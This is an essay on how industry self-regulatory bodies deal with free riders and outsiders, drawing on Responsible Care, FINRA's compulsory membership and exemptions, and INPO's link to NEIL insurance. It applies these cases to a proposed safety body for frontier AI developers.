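# Outsiders and Free Riders in Industry Safety Bodies, from FINRA, INPO and WANO to Frontier AI

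## Free riders, outsiders and the ways to compel membership

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, run or funded by an industry, that sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government supervisor. American examples are the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects nuclear plants. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body for the most capable AI models, reportedly with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Firms often set up such bodies because outsiders judge them together. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of American chemical makers, describes how firms usually agree on a common code of conduct because a few poor performers can bring regulation on everyone.

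A self-regulatory organization's rules bind only its members. A free rider is a firm that benefits from the body's work, such as through public trust or fewer accidents, without paying or complying. An outsider is a firm that the body cannot bind, whether or not it benefits. Many firms are both, but the remedies differ. A domestic manufacturer that stays out to save money is a free rider, and its own government could pass a law forcing it to join. A foreign company with no customers or assets in the body's home country is harder to compel because no one there has much leverage over it. It may gain nothing from the industry's good reputation in that country and may still cause the kind of accident that members spend money to prevent.

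### Weakest links and leakage

The damage that one non-member can do depends on how the firms' efforts combine. Many shared benefits add up across contributors. If nine of ten equally dirty factories clean their chimneys, the town gets nine-tenths of the possible improvement. Other benefits, which economists call weakest-link goods, depend on the worst contributor. A city wall, for example, protects only as well as its lowest stretch. If x₁ to xₙ are the levels of care taken by n firms, the benefit depends on the sum x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ in the first case and on the minimum of x₁ to xₙ in the second.

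An industry's reputation is partly shared, like the wall. King and Lenox recount that the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in the 1980s, damaged the reputation of the entire chemical industry. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole, so the accident also hurt careful firms that had no part in it.

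Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted from theory that there would be least free riding for weakest-link goods, where the lowest contribution sets the total, and most where the highest contribution sets it. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. Participants in a weakest-link group have a reason to contribute because anyone who slackens lowers the total for everyone, themselves included. But this incentive depends on every participant caring about the total. If one firm will never contribute, extra care by the others cannot raise the minimum, and they lose their reason to take it.

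Leakage, the movement of an activity from firms under a rule to firms outside it, makes matters worse. In an invented example, ten equal firms together do 1,000 jobs a year, and each job has a 2 per cent chance of an accident, so the industry expects 20 accidents. Nine firms join a safety body and halve their rate. Accidents fall to 11, of which the remaining firm causes two. But the rules also raise the members' prices, and half of their customers move to the firm that stayed out. Accidents rise to 15.5, which cancels half of the gain. If the non-member's accident rate had been 4 per cent all along, the industry would have started with 22 accidents and ended with 26.5, more than if the nine had never formed the body.

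In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson described a closely related mechanism in price cartels. A firm outside the cartel can keep expanding at the higher price and take the members' sales, unless its own costs rise steeply as it grows. He concluded that such collusion almost always needs every firm in the market to take part. A safety code that raises members' costs gives a non-member a similar chance to take their sales.

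### A test for membership

A simple inequality shows when a firm will join. Let R be the value to the firm of the shared benefit that the body already produces, and ΔR the change in that benefit which the firm's own joining causes. Let m be the firm's private gain from joining (training, say, or technical advice), c the cost of membership and compliance, L what the firm loses by staying out, and p the chance that somebody actually imposes that loss. A firm that joins receives R + ΔR + m − c. A firm that stays out receives R − pL. Joining is the better choice if

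m + pL + ΔR > c.

R does not affect the firm's decision to join, because the firm receives it either way. A body can therefore be very valuable to an industry and still attract no members.

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars a year. Each firm has a cost c of 20 and a private gain m of 5, and p is 0.9. The shared benefit R is worth 50 to any firm that enjoys it, and no single firm changes it by joining (ΔR = 0). The last row is for a developer that sells nothing and publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that allow anyone to run it.

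| Firm | L | m + pL + ΔR | c | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any firm, with no compulsion | 0 | 5 | 20 | No |
| Domestic AI lab with 500 of profit at stake | 500 | 5 + 450 = 455 | 20 | Yes |
| Foreign AI lab with 10 at stake | 10 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 20 | No |
| Publisher of free weights with no sales | 0 | 5 | 20 | No |

Without compulsion every firm stays out, although each would be 35 better off (50 + 5 − 20) if all joined than if none did. The domestic lab has 500 at stake and joins once the chance of losing it passes 3 per cent, so even slack enforcement would be enough. No amount of enforcement would bring in the foreign lab, because even if the loss were certain, the left side would reach only 15. The body would have to offer it better services, make compliance cheaper for it or find somebody who controls something the lab values more. A rule that is cheaper to follow may also be weaker,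 which would reduce the benefit that the body exists to provide.

The inequality assumes that a firm knows its own p and decides by calculating profit, but real managers do not always behave that way. King and Lenox allow that some may join an association by mindlessly copying others. A developer may also publish its weights out of conviction, in which case losing a sales channel would not persuade it.

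### Few firms and many

The assumption that ΔR equals zero suits an industry with hundreds of small firms but fails in one with only a handful, which was Olson's main point about group size. A firm that pays for a shared benefit receives only a fraction of it. In Olson's notation, a member will provide the good alone if Fᵢ > C/V, where Fᵢ is its fraction of the group's gain, V is the gain to the whole group and C is the total cost.

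Suppose that when a firm joins, it adds 100 to the benefit shared across the industry, and that m is still 5 and c is still 20. In an industry of four equal firms, the joining firm receives 25 of that 100, so it joins without any threat (25 + 5 > 20). If there are a hundred equal firms, it receives only 1 and stays out (1 + 5 < 20). A firm joins without a threat when its share of the added benefit is above 15 per cent.

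Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain even by paying the entire cost itself, and he presumed that such a group would get its benefit. He called a large group "latent" if no member's contribution made a noticeable difference to any other member, and he argued that such a group would not act without coercion or some separate reward. An intermediate group is small enough for members to notice a defector but has no member willing to pay the entire cost. Olson thought the outcome for these groups was indeterminate, since each member might or might not keep paying for fear that the others would stop.

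Free riding remains a problem even in small groups, which usually provide too little of a shared good because each member ignores the gain to the rest. The largest member also pays more than its share of the cost, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Once a big firm has paid for what it wants, a small one already has more than it would have bought for itself. The big firm also cannot credibly threaten to stop paying, since it would lose the most.

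With a weakest-link good, ΔR can be as large as the whole benefit or as small as zero. If every other firm has joined and the benefit of 50 is lost unless the last one joins too, ΔR for that last firm is the full 50, and it joins (55 > 20). It may demand concessions first. Olson observed that any single holdout has extraordinary bargaining power when a scheme needs unanimous participation. If one firm outside the body's reach is certain to remain careless, ΔR falls to zero for all the others, and the first row of the table applies to them again.

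### Who can impose the loss

Most steps a body can take to increase membership raise either m or pL. Olson called both "selective incentives" because, unlike the shared benefit, they apply to each firm or person individually. His best examples come from the professions and the unions, and show that many parties other than a government can put non-members at a disadvantage.

A statute is the most direct source of L. Many American state legislatures required every practising lawyer to belong to the state bar association, so a lawyer who stayed out could not practise at all. A licensing system can create L less directly. State governments often let professional bodies discipline practitioners, which gave practitioners reason to stay on good terms with the association even where the law did not require membership.

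Much of the pressure on American doctors to join medical societies came from insurers and suppliers. Olson describes a doctor who founded a cooperative hospital, lost his place in his medical society, and then lost his malpractice insurance and the chance to have other doctors testify for him. By the 1960s non-members could usually buy cover, apparently at higher rates, so L had shrunk from the loss of the practice itself to a difference in premiums. Hospital posts were harder to replace. The American Medical Association backed a resolution advising hospitals that trained interns to staff themselves only with members of local medical societies, and a doctor outside the society could not get a hospital post.

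Customers can also compel membership by refusing to buy from non-members. Trade unions offer a version of this, since employers buy workers' labour. Early American unions with mainly political aims did not last. According to Olson, unions became stable and powerful when they turned to bargaining with employers, who could make union membership a condition of the job.

Finally, a trade association can require its members to follow a safety code or leave. A firm that leaves loses only the association's services, which may be worth little to it. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law also restricts the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another. This seriously handicaps any body that tries to discipline an industry without outside help.

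Rewards can partly replace threats. In a Michigan survey that Olson cites, the American Medical Association's journal reached 89 per cent of doctors, while fewer than 30 per cent read any medical literature beyond it and the state society journals. Olson thought the American Association of University Professors had no comparable hold on academics because separate learned societies published the journals and ran the conferences. But a reward works alone only if it is worth more than the cost of compliance, and complying with strict safety rules costs far more than an association's dues.

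### Responsible Care, a body without sanctions

The American chemical industry tried to do without L almost entirely. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and in October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten guiding principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. All members of the association, about 180 firms that made most of the industry's output by volume, had to adopt it. The codes prescribed activities but let each firm set its own targets. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying by how much.

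Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. No third party had to check it. The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the inequality, L was small and p was close to zero.

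There were still serious reasons to expect it to work. Executives might shame laggards in closed meetings, the codes might change what managers considered normal, and firms might learn cheaper ways to cut waste from each other. But Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists two dangers besides free riding: dirty firms may join to hide among clean ones (adverse selection), and members may sign the code but not follow it (moral hazard).

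King and Lenox tested these expectations using the toxic emissions that American manufacturers reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business. They counted a facility as a poor performer if it emitted more than predicted, then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

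Large firms, well-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to join, much as Olson's argument about the great and the small would suggest. So were firms that polluted more than others in their sector. In the main regressions, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. The gap lost statistical significance once the model allowed for fixed differences between firms, but that model relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The paper therefore advises caution about any claim of harm and concludes with more confidence that membership brought no benefit. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members did clean up, but no faster than non-members.

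Self-selection is the main weakness of this comparison. Firms that expected trouble in cutting pollution may have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raised this objection in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their later article. They also distrusted the older study's output figures, because a plant whose production fell by a fifth might report a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80. To deal with self-selection, they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant under study. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member's plant too, although nothing in Louisiana had changed.

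In the early version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the correction moved the estimate in the programme's favour, which suggests that firms with trouble cutting pollution were indeed more likely to join. Even so, members' plants did not reduce their pollution intensity relative to comparable plants of non-members. The published article, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline. The method still assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper for a firm to clean up another, which is open to doubt when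 a company's plants share engineers.

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members' safety improved. This is probably because an explosion damages the firm's own plant, while routine emissions mostly affect the neighbours. Advice on preventing explosions therefore has a large m, and a firm may follow it without any threat.

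The programme also seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008) found that it reduced the spillover of harm from participants to the broader industry, and King reported in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that it had raised chemical firms' stock prices by reducing public concern. Both effects could have occurred without plants becoming cleaner. As King and Lenox had warned, a trade association can protect its members by influencing public perception without fixing the underlying problem.

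The industry tightened the scheme. A defence of it in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) cited a modernised management system that replaced the old codes and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, every participant had to obtain independent certification. King's later article also reported better conduct by members, who had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. Certification raises p by making shirkers easier to find, but it does not by itself raise L, and a firm that dislikes the auditor can still resign.

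King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, with enough access to judge each firm. Their model was nuclear power, where the government regulator backed INPO. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, also draw on nuclear power, and on aviation, to argue that voluntary bodies can serve an important function in AI safety. Neither comparison can rest on the kind of test that was possible with chemical plants, where researchers could compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost all firms tend to join such a programme at about the same time, which leaves few non-members to study.

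## How brokers were brought into FINRA

Chemical firms that neglected Responsible Care lost almost nothing, but American securities firms could lose money by staying out of their industry's body, even in its early days. Congress took 45 years to move from that arrangement to the one in force since 1983, under which most securities firms must join to trade legally.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges govern their own members under federal supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped never to use it. But much trading took place off the exchanges, in the over-the-counter market, where dealers traded directly with customers and each other. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank, the Maloney Act of 1938 extended the same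 philosophy to this market and eventually led to the creation of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor.

### The dealer discount

The Maloney Act left membership voluntary, but it allowed NASD to forbid its members to give non-members better prices than they gave the public. Dealers normally sell to each other at a discount, and a small firm's income can come largely from the difference between the dealer price and the public price.

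Suppose a wholesaler sells a share to the public for $20.00 and to other dealers for $19.50 (all figures here are invented). To fill a customer's order for 100 shares, a small firm buys them at the dealer price, sells them at $20.00 and keeps $50. With 2,000 such orders a year it earns $100,000, which leaves $30,000 after $70,000 of rent and wages.

Now suppose that every wholesaler belongs to NASD and the small firm does not. The firm must pay $20.00 like anyone else. It can resell at $20.00 and earn nothing, or charge $20.50 and lose its customers to a cheaper competitor, and either way it cannot pay its rent. If membership costs $10,000 a year in dues and compliance, joining saves a business that makes $30,000.

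A firm that needs members for only some of its orders loses less. At $50 an order, it would have to place 200 orders a year with members before the lost discounts equaled the $10,000 cost of joining. The pressure to join therefore increased as NASD grew, because each dealer that joined left non-members with one fewer place to get the dealer price. But a firm that obtained all its securities directly from the companies or funds that issued them lost no discount, however large NASD became.

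NASD had no authority over non-members, but it could punish a member that sold to one at the dealer price. It needed that power because any single member could profit by quietly offering non-members the discount. The usual antitrust limits did not apply to this penalty because Congress had authorised it. FINRA's rules have the same protection today. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that rival brokers can coordinate on standards of conduct without antitrust liability because Congress put the structure into statute.

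### A second system for non-members

Amendments to the Exchange Act in 1964 gave the SEC the job of regulating non-members directly, through a programme called SECO (for "SEC only"). In September 1965 the agency issued rules on the qualifications and fees of brokers and dealers who did not belong to an association. A firm could still stay out of NASD, but staying out no longer let it avoid this kind of regulation.

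In terms of the earlier inequality, SECO reduced the saving from staying out. If s is what a non-member pays to satisfy the SEC, joining is the better choice when

m + pL + ΔR > c − s.

If SECO costs the firm in the example $6,000 and c is still $10,000, joining costs only $4,000 more than staying out. The firm then joins if it would place more than 80 orders a year with members, rather than the more than 200 needed before. If SECO cost as much as NASD membership, even a tiny discount would be enough. But a firm with no use for the discount would still choose whichever regulator was cheaper or less demanding.

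SECO also gave the SEC work that Congress had not wanted the federal government to do. The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023), which sets out a later change to the membership rules, lists Congress's reasons for favouring self-regulation. Legislators thought effective federal regulation of the industry's inner workings would be prohibitively expensive and inefficient. They wanted people who understood complicated trading practices to help write and enforce the rules. They also valued a private body's ability to set detailed rules of business conduct and standards such as "just and equitable principles of trade".

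Under SECO, the SEC had to maintain qualification rules, fees and oversight for non-members while NASD did similar work for its members, so the country paid for two systems. The SEC also had to supervise firms without the industry's close involvement, the supposed advantage of self-regulation. SECO was therefore a costly and rather weak substitute for membership, although it did close the worst gap, in which non-members escaped both regulators' conduct rules.

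Meanwhile, according to the Cato Institute, Congress passed legislation in 1975 that subjected more of the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions to federal approval or review. The legislation also gave the SEC more power to change those rules and to enforce the law directly. When membership became compulsory in 1983, the government already had extensive power over the body firms had to join.

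### Compulsory membership

The 1983 law ended SECO and required the firms it had covered to join an association. The SEC eliminated the programme's rules that November. Section 15(b)(8) of the Exchange Act now prohibits a registered broker or dealer from carrying out securities transactions unless it belongs to a registered national securities association or trades only on an exchange where it is a member. The section exempts transactions in a few short-term instruments, such as commercial paper.

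FINRA is the only such association for the general securities business, so a broker cannot choose a more lenient one. The National Futures Association also has that status, but only for certain firms that deal in futures on securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, according to Thomas, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget.

A firm that FINRA expels can no longer trade over the counter or on exchanges where it is not a member, and few brokers could serve their customers under those limits. FINRA can also impose fines, order restitution, suspend a firm or permanently bar an individual. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Constitutional challenges to these powers include *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*.

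In the example, L used to be the value of the dealer discount, which was zero for some firms. After 1983, L became almost the whole business of any firm that traded beyond its own exchange. The probability p also rose close to one for new entrants, because a firm's SEC registration generally does not take effect until the firm has joined an association or the exchange where it does all its trading. The SEC can withhold permission to start from an honest applicant that has not joined, so it does not have to catch the firm trading without membership.

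Congress could do this because brokers and dealers already had to register with the SEC. The law thus defined who they were, and the SEC knew where to find them and could act against firms that traded without registering. The 1983 law only had to add one condition to registration. Without an existing registration requirement, Congress would first have had to decide which firms to cover and create an authority to keep those that did not comply out of the market.

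Oversight by the SEC was just as important. A private association that can close down a firm needs somebody to check its decisions, especially when the firm's competitors help to run it. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals from its disciplinary decisions. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), which proposes a similar body for AI developers. These checks do not guarantee good decisions, but they make it easier to justify forcing an unwilling firm to obey a private organisation.

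### The exemption for exchange members

The law also let the SEC exempt firms from membership where this was consistent with the public interest and the protection of investors. The most important exemption, now called Rule 15b9-1, began in 1965 as part of the SEC's rules for firms outside the association. The SEC intended it for specialists and other traders on exchange floors, who occasionally earned a little money from over-the-counter business. It covered exchange members that carried no customer accounts and earned no more than $1,000 a year from trading elsewhere.

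In 1976 the SEC stopped counting income from a firm's trades for its own account if the firm made them with or through another registered broker or dealer. This was a small concession to floor traders, who might want to trade on another exchange through one of its members. But it set no limit on how much of this trading a firm could do, and the SEC left it in place after membership became compulsory in 1983.

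By 2023 the United States had 24 registered exchanges and many other trading venues. Firms with fast computers traded across all of them for their own accounts. A firm that joined one exchange and had no customers could trade hundreds of billions of dollars of shares elsewhere without belonging to FINRA. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, described the exemption that allowed this as "older than the cell phone era" in a press release (SEC, 2023).

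The SEC estimated the size of the gap from brokers' filings and records of share orders. Its figures for the registered exchange members outside FINRA are below. Dollar amounts count both purchases and sales.

| | September 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms outside FINRA | 73 | 64 |
| Those that placed orders in listed shares | 53 | 45 |
| Their off-exchange trading in listed shares | $440 billion | $405 billion |
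| Share of all such trading | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Their trading on exchanges they had not joined | $311 billion | $262 billion |

FINRA had about fifty member firms for every firm outside it, but a few of the outsiders were very large. In April 2023, 12 of them accounted for 90 per cent of the group's off-exchange share trading, and one alone accounted for $222 billion, or about 55 per cent. In options, 48 of the 73 outside firms identified in 2022 initiated between 16 and 27 per cent of daily trading by number of contracts, although they did very little of it on exchanges they had not joined.

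The gap was wider still in US government bonds, known as Treasuries, because they trade entirely off exchanges. Neither an exchange nor FINRA directly oversaw this part of an exempt firm's business. In 2022, seven of the exempt firms traded more than $6 trillion of Treasuries on large electronic venues, or 3.67 per cent of the volume that FINRA's reporting system recorded. Exempt firms did not have to report their Treasury trades to that system, as FINRA members did, so their trades appeared there only if a FINRA member had taken part.

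Several exchanges and trading firms argued that compulsory membership would be expensive and duplicate existing supervision. They pointed out that exchanges already regulated these firms and could follow trading across the country through the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared database of orders. Many exchanges had also hired FINRA to monitor trading for them.

Those contracts gave FINRA much less power than membership would. An exchange could end its contract or let it expire, and while the contract lasted, the exchange kept legal responsibility and made the final decision on each case. FINRA had to apply each exchange's own rules as that exchange interpreted them, so two firms that traded in the same way could face different standards. The contracts did not cover Treasuries. FINRA added that it could find suspicious trading by a non-member in the shared database but had no authority from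 the database to investigate or punish it.

FINRA told the SEC that non-members were potential respondents in 5 per cent of its market investigations in 2020 and 2021. That is close to non-members' later share of off-exchange trading in listed shares, so it is no clear sign that they misbehaved more often than members. The comparison is rough, because the investigations also covered other assets and trading across exchanges. The SEC's figures are good evidence that a lot of trading took place outside FINRA's direct authority, but they do not show how much harm resulted, or how many firms chose their business model to avoid membership, which would be leakage in the strict sense.

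The SEC proposed narrowing the exemption in 2015 and again in 2022, and adopted the change in August 2023. The change removed both the $1,000 allowance and the unlimited allowance for a firm's own trading. The SEC responded to concerns about duplication by saying that the law already lets it relieve one regulator of work that another is doing, for example by naming a single body to examine a firm's finances. Firms had to comply by 6 September 2024, and FINRA introduced a shorter application for some of the firms that now had to join.

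Some of the 64 firms may not have had to join FINRA. A firm can still stay out if it trades only on exchanges it belongs to. Of the 64, 22 belonged to just one exchange and 18 belonged to more than ten. A firm that trades only listed shares or options could therefore stay out by buying more exchange memberships and giving up its other trading. A Treasury dealer cannot do this, because no exchange trades Treasuries.

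Two narrow exemptions from FINRA membership remain for exchange members without customer accounts. One covers orders that the firm's own exchange sends elsewhere to comply with rules against trading at a worse price than another market displays. The firm did not choose to trade at the second venue, so the SEC does not require it to join FINRA because of those trades. The other covers the stock trade in an order that combines a stock with an option on it.

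The wording of the first exemption may soon change because it cites Rule 611, the price-protection rule for shares, which the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing in June 2026. The proposal includes conforming changes to Rule 15b9-1, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026). Separate price protection for options would stay. The membership requirement does not depend on Rule 611, so abolishing the rule would not by itself bring back the old exemption.

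A newer SEC order may have opened a different gap. Mondaq's *Regulation By Rulemaking*, a legal briefing, describes a five-year exemption, in force since 17 September 2026, for certain venues that trade shares as digital tokens. Qualifying firms that supply these venues with their own money and securities do not legally count as dealers for that activity. Because section 15(b)(8) applies to registered brokers and dealers, such a firm presumably does not need FINRA membership for it.

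The SEC limited how large this business can become. Venues in the lower tier may trade at most 75 stocks and 0.25 per cent of average daily volume, while those in the upper tier may trade 250 stocks and 2.5 per cent. Affiliated venues must add their trading together, and repeated breaches of the volume limit halt trading in the affected stock for three months. The 1976 allowance had no comparable limit, so an exemption for floor traders came to cover a firm that traded $222 billion off-exchange in a month.

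### Foreign brokers and their American chaperones

A broker in London or Tokyo can ignore FINRA if it does business only outside the United States. If it solicits Americans in the United States or trades with anyone there, it generally has to register with the SEC and therefore join FINRA. Registration would bring its entire operation under American regulation, including business with no American connection. Mondaq's *Rule 15a-6 Of The Securities Exchange Act*, a guide for foreign firms, describes registration as generally impractical or too burdensome.

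Rule 15a-6 lets foreign brokers do limited American business without registering. A foreign broker may trade foreign securities on a foreign market for an American investor if it did not solicit the business. The SEC defines solicitation broadly, so a broker cannot safely advertise to Americans and then treat their orders as unsolicited. The broker may also send research to American investors under certain conditions. It may approach some clients directly, including American citizens who live abroad, foreigners temporarily in the United States, and banks that act as brokers or dealers.

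A foreign broker can solicit American institutional investors, such as pension funds, through an SEC-registered firm, which lawyers call a "chaperone". The foreign broker does not have to join FINRA, but the chaperone normally does because it is a registered broker.

An invented example shows why both sides might accept this. A foreign broker could earn $10 million a year from American pension funds, but American regulation of its worldwide business would cost it $50 million, so it would rather give up the pension funds than register. If it can pay a chaperone $1 million a year and keep the rest of its operation outside American regulation, it earns $9 million. The chaperone has legal duties in these transactions and is within American regulators' reach, and the pension funds can buy foreign securities through a specialist.

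The arrangement leaves the foreign broker an outsider in almost everything else it does. FINRA cannot inspect its whole business or expel it, and its own government is responsible for dealing with poor conduct towards customers at home. The American rules influence the broker because it wants access to clients in the United States. They have much less influence over a firm that is content with unsolicited orders, and none over one that does not want American business.

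### Brokers who change licences

Individuals can also leave FINRA's reach and sometimes keep the same customers. FINRA can bar a person from working for its member firms, but other authorities license other parts of the financial industry. State governments license people who sell insurance, so someone who can no longer sell shares might still sell the same saver a fixed annuity, an insurance contract that pays a regular income.

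The legal scholars Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson have studied brokers who leave FINRA's oversight and work under other financial licences. Section 15(b)(8) cannot prevent this leakage, because these people no longer do the work for which FINRA membership is compulsory. Nor can FINRA revoke a state insurance licence. When a barred broker applies for one, FINRA's bar protects savers only if the state checks the applicant's disciplinary record and is willing to refuse a licence because of it.

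## How American nuclear operators were brought into INPO

Brokers join FINRA because a statute requires it. Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to INPO, although no statute names it. Much of the pressure to stay comes from an insurer that the operators own, because they use its policies to meet the terms of their federal licences.

In March 1979 the reactor core in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. President Carter set up a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. A later presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), described what followed in *Changing Business as Usual* while looking for ways to make oil drilling safer. The Kemeny Commission wanted strict federal rules, but it also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of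 excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the industry created INPO as a nonprofit organisation.

INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. At the time of the spill commission's report, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks inspecting each site every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO does not publish its findings, but it notifies the NRC of serious problems at a plant.

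Operators have a commercial reason to want this advice. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent three decades later. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that difference is about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, worth $79 million at an illustrative price of $30 per megawatt-hour. If INPO's advice accounted for a tenth of the gain, it would be worth nearly $8 million a year to the operator. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or slightly under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors then running.

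Utility officials give INPO much of the credit for the improvement, but nobody can check this by comparing members with non-members. Still, the private gain from joining (m in the earlier inequality) was probably much larger than for a chemical firm in Responsible Care. The main expense was the work inspectors recommended, which could cost far more than the dues.

### From the licence to INPO membership

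A company needs a licence from the NRC to run a nuclear power plant in the United States, and it cannot avoid this requirement by moving abroad because the plant would remain in the country.

As a condition of its licence, an operator must carry insurance to stabilise and decontaminate its own reactor and site after an accident, under 10 CFR 50.54(w). *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, an NRC fact sheet from July 2025, gives the minimum as $1.06 billion for each site. The NRC introduced the rule after Three Mile Island because it feared that an operator might be unable to pay for the clean-up, and it raised the required amount in August 1987.

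Operators cannot reduce this cover without an exemption from the NRC. Duke Energy Florida, for example, had to request one to cut its insurance from $1.06 billion to $50 million at a site where it was still storing spent fuel (Federal Register, 2016).

NEIL is the only company that currently sells the required insurance, according to the NRC. It is a mutual, owned by its policyholders. American operators founded their first nuclear insurance mutual in 1973, according to *The NTPL Insurance Market Today*, so the model is older than INPO. Operators may also buy much more cover than the law requires. *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Hyde, 2007), a letter to the NRC from the operator of the South Texas plant, lists NEIL policies worth $2.75 billion, about two and a half times the legal minimum. An operator that wanted this much cover would need NEIL even if the NRC dropped its insurance requirement.

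NEIL in turn requires licence holders to be active members of INPO. An operator that leaves must promptly notify NEIL and show how it will arrange equivalent oversight. The spill commission reported that this had never happened, and that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from any member that dropped out of INPO. The evidence for this last step is the commission's account of a private insurer's terms, whereas federal rules and NRC documents establish the earlier steps.

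The chain has some gaps. eCFR's *Insurance required to stabilize and decontaminate plant following an accident*, the rule for plants under the NRC's newer Part 53 licences, accepts an equivalent amount of protection in place of insurance. It also lowers the $1.06 billion minimum if private insurers do not generally offer that much. An operator whose cover falls short has 60 days to take all reasonable steps to restore it, so losing a policy would not immediately close the plant.

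These ways of avoiding INPO are expensive. A utility that set aside $1.06 billion of its own money would give up $53 million a year if it could have earned 5 per cent elsewhere. It would also have to clean up after an accident with no insurer to share the cost. A utility that wanted to keep NEIL's cover without INPO would have to build a substitute for an organisation with about 400 employees and access to experts from every other operator.

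Suppose the operator of the 1,000-megawatt reactor spends $11 million a year on INPO's dues and on following its recommendations, and gets advice worth $8 million. If the reactor runs 90 per cent of the time, it sells about $237 million of electricity a year at the same invented price. Most of its costs would continue if it closed, so the operator could lose nearly all of that revenue. A chance of closure of little more than 1 per cent a year is then enough to justify the $3 million net cost of membership.

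NEIL's membership condition helps explain why operators stay in INPO, but it cannot explain why they founded it in December 1979, because NEIL dates from 1980, according to Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*. The utilities were probably responding to the Kemeny Commission's demand and the fear that another accident would ruin the whole industry.

### Paying for another company's accident

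That fear has a financial basis in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers injuries and property damage to the public and is separate from NEIL's site insurance. Each site's owner must buy $500 million of liability insurance from a pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident causes more damage than that, the operators of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess. Their contributions are called retrospective premiums because they fall due only after an accident.

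The limit is about $158 million per reactor, and there are 95 reactors in the scheme (94 in operation and one closed unit in California). If an accident caused $10 billion of covered damage, the site's own insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the remaining $9.5 billion would be split among the reactors at $100 million each. A company with ten reactors on the other side of the country would owe $1 billion, even if it had run all of them perfectly.

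The shared layer can provide up to about $15 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, each operator can owe up to 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to a little over $16 billion. Congress decides on any further relief. The limit per reactor was $75.5 million when NRC (1997) described the scheme, so it has roughly doubled before adjusting for inflation.

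NEIL's policies add a similar obligation for damage to the plants themselves. The South Texas plant's policy for 2014, which Clark (2015) supplied to the NRC in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*, had an annual premium of $4.785 million and provided for a retrospective premium of ten times that amount, $47.85 million.

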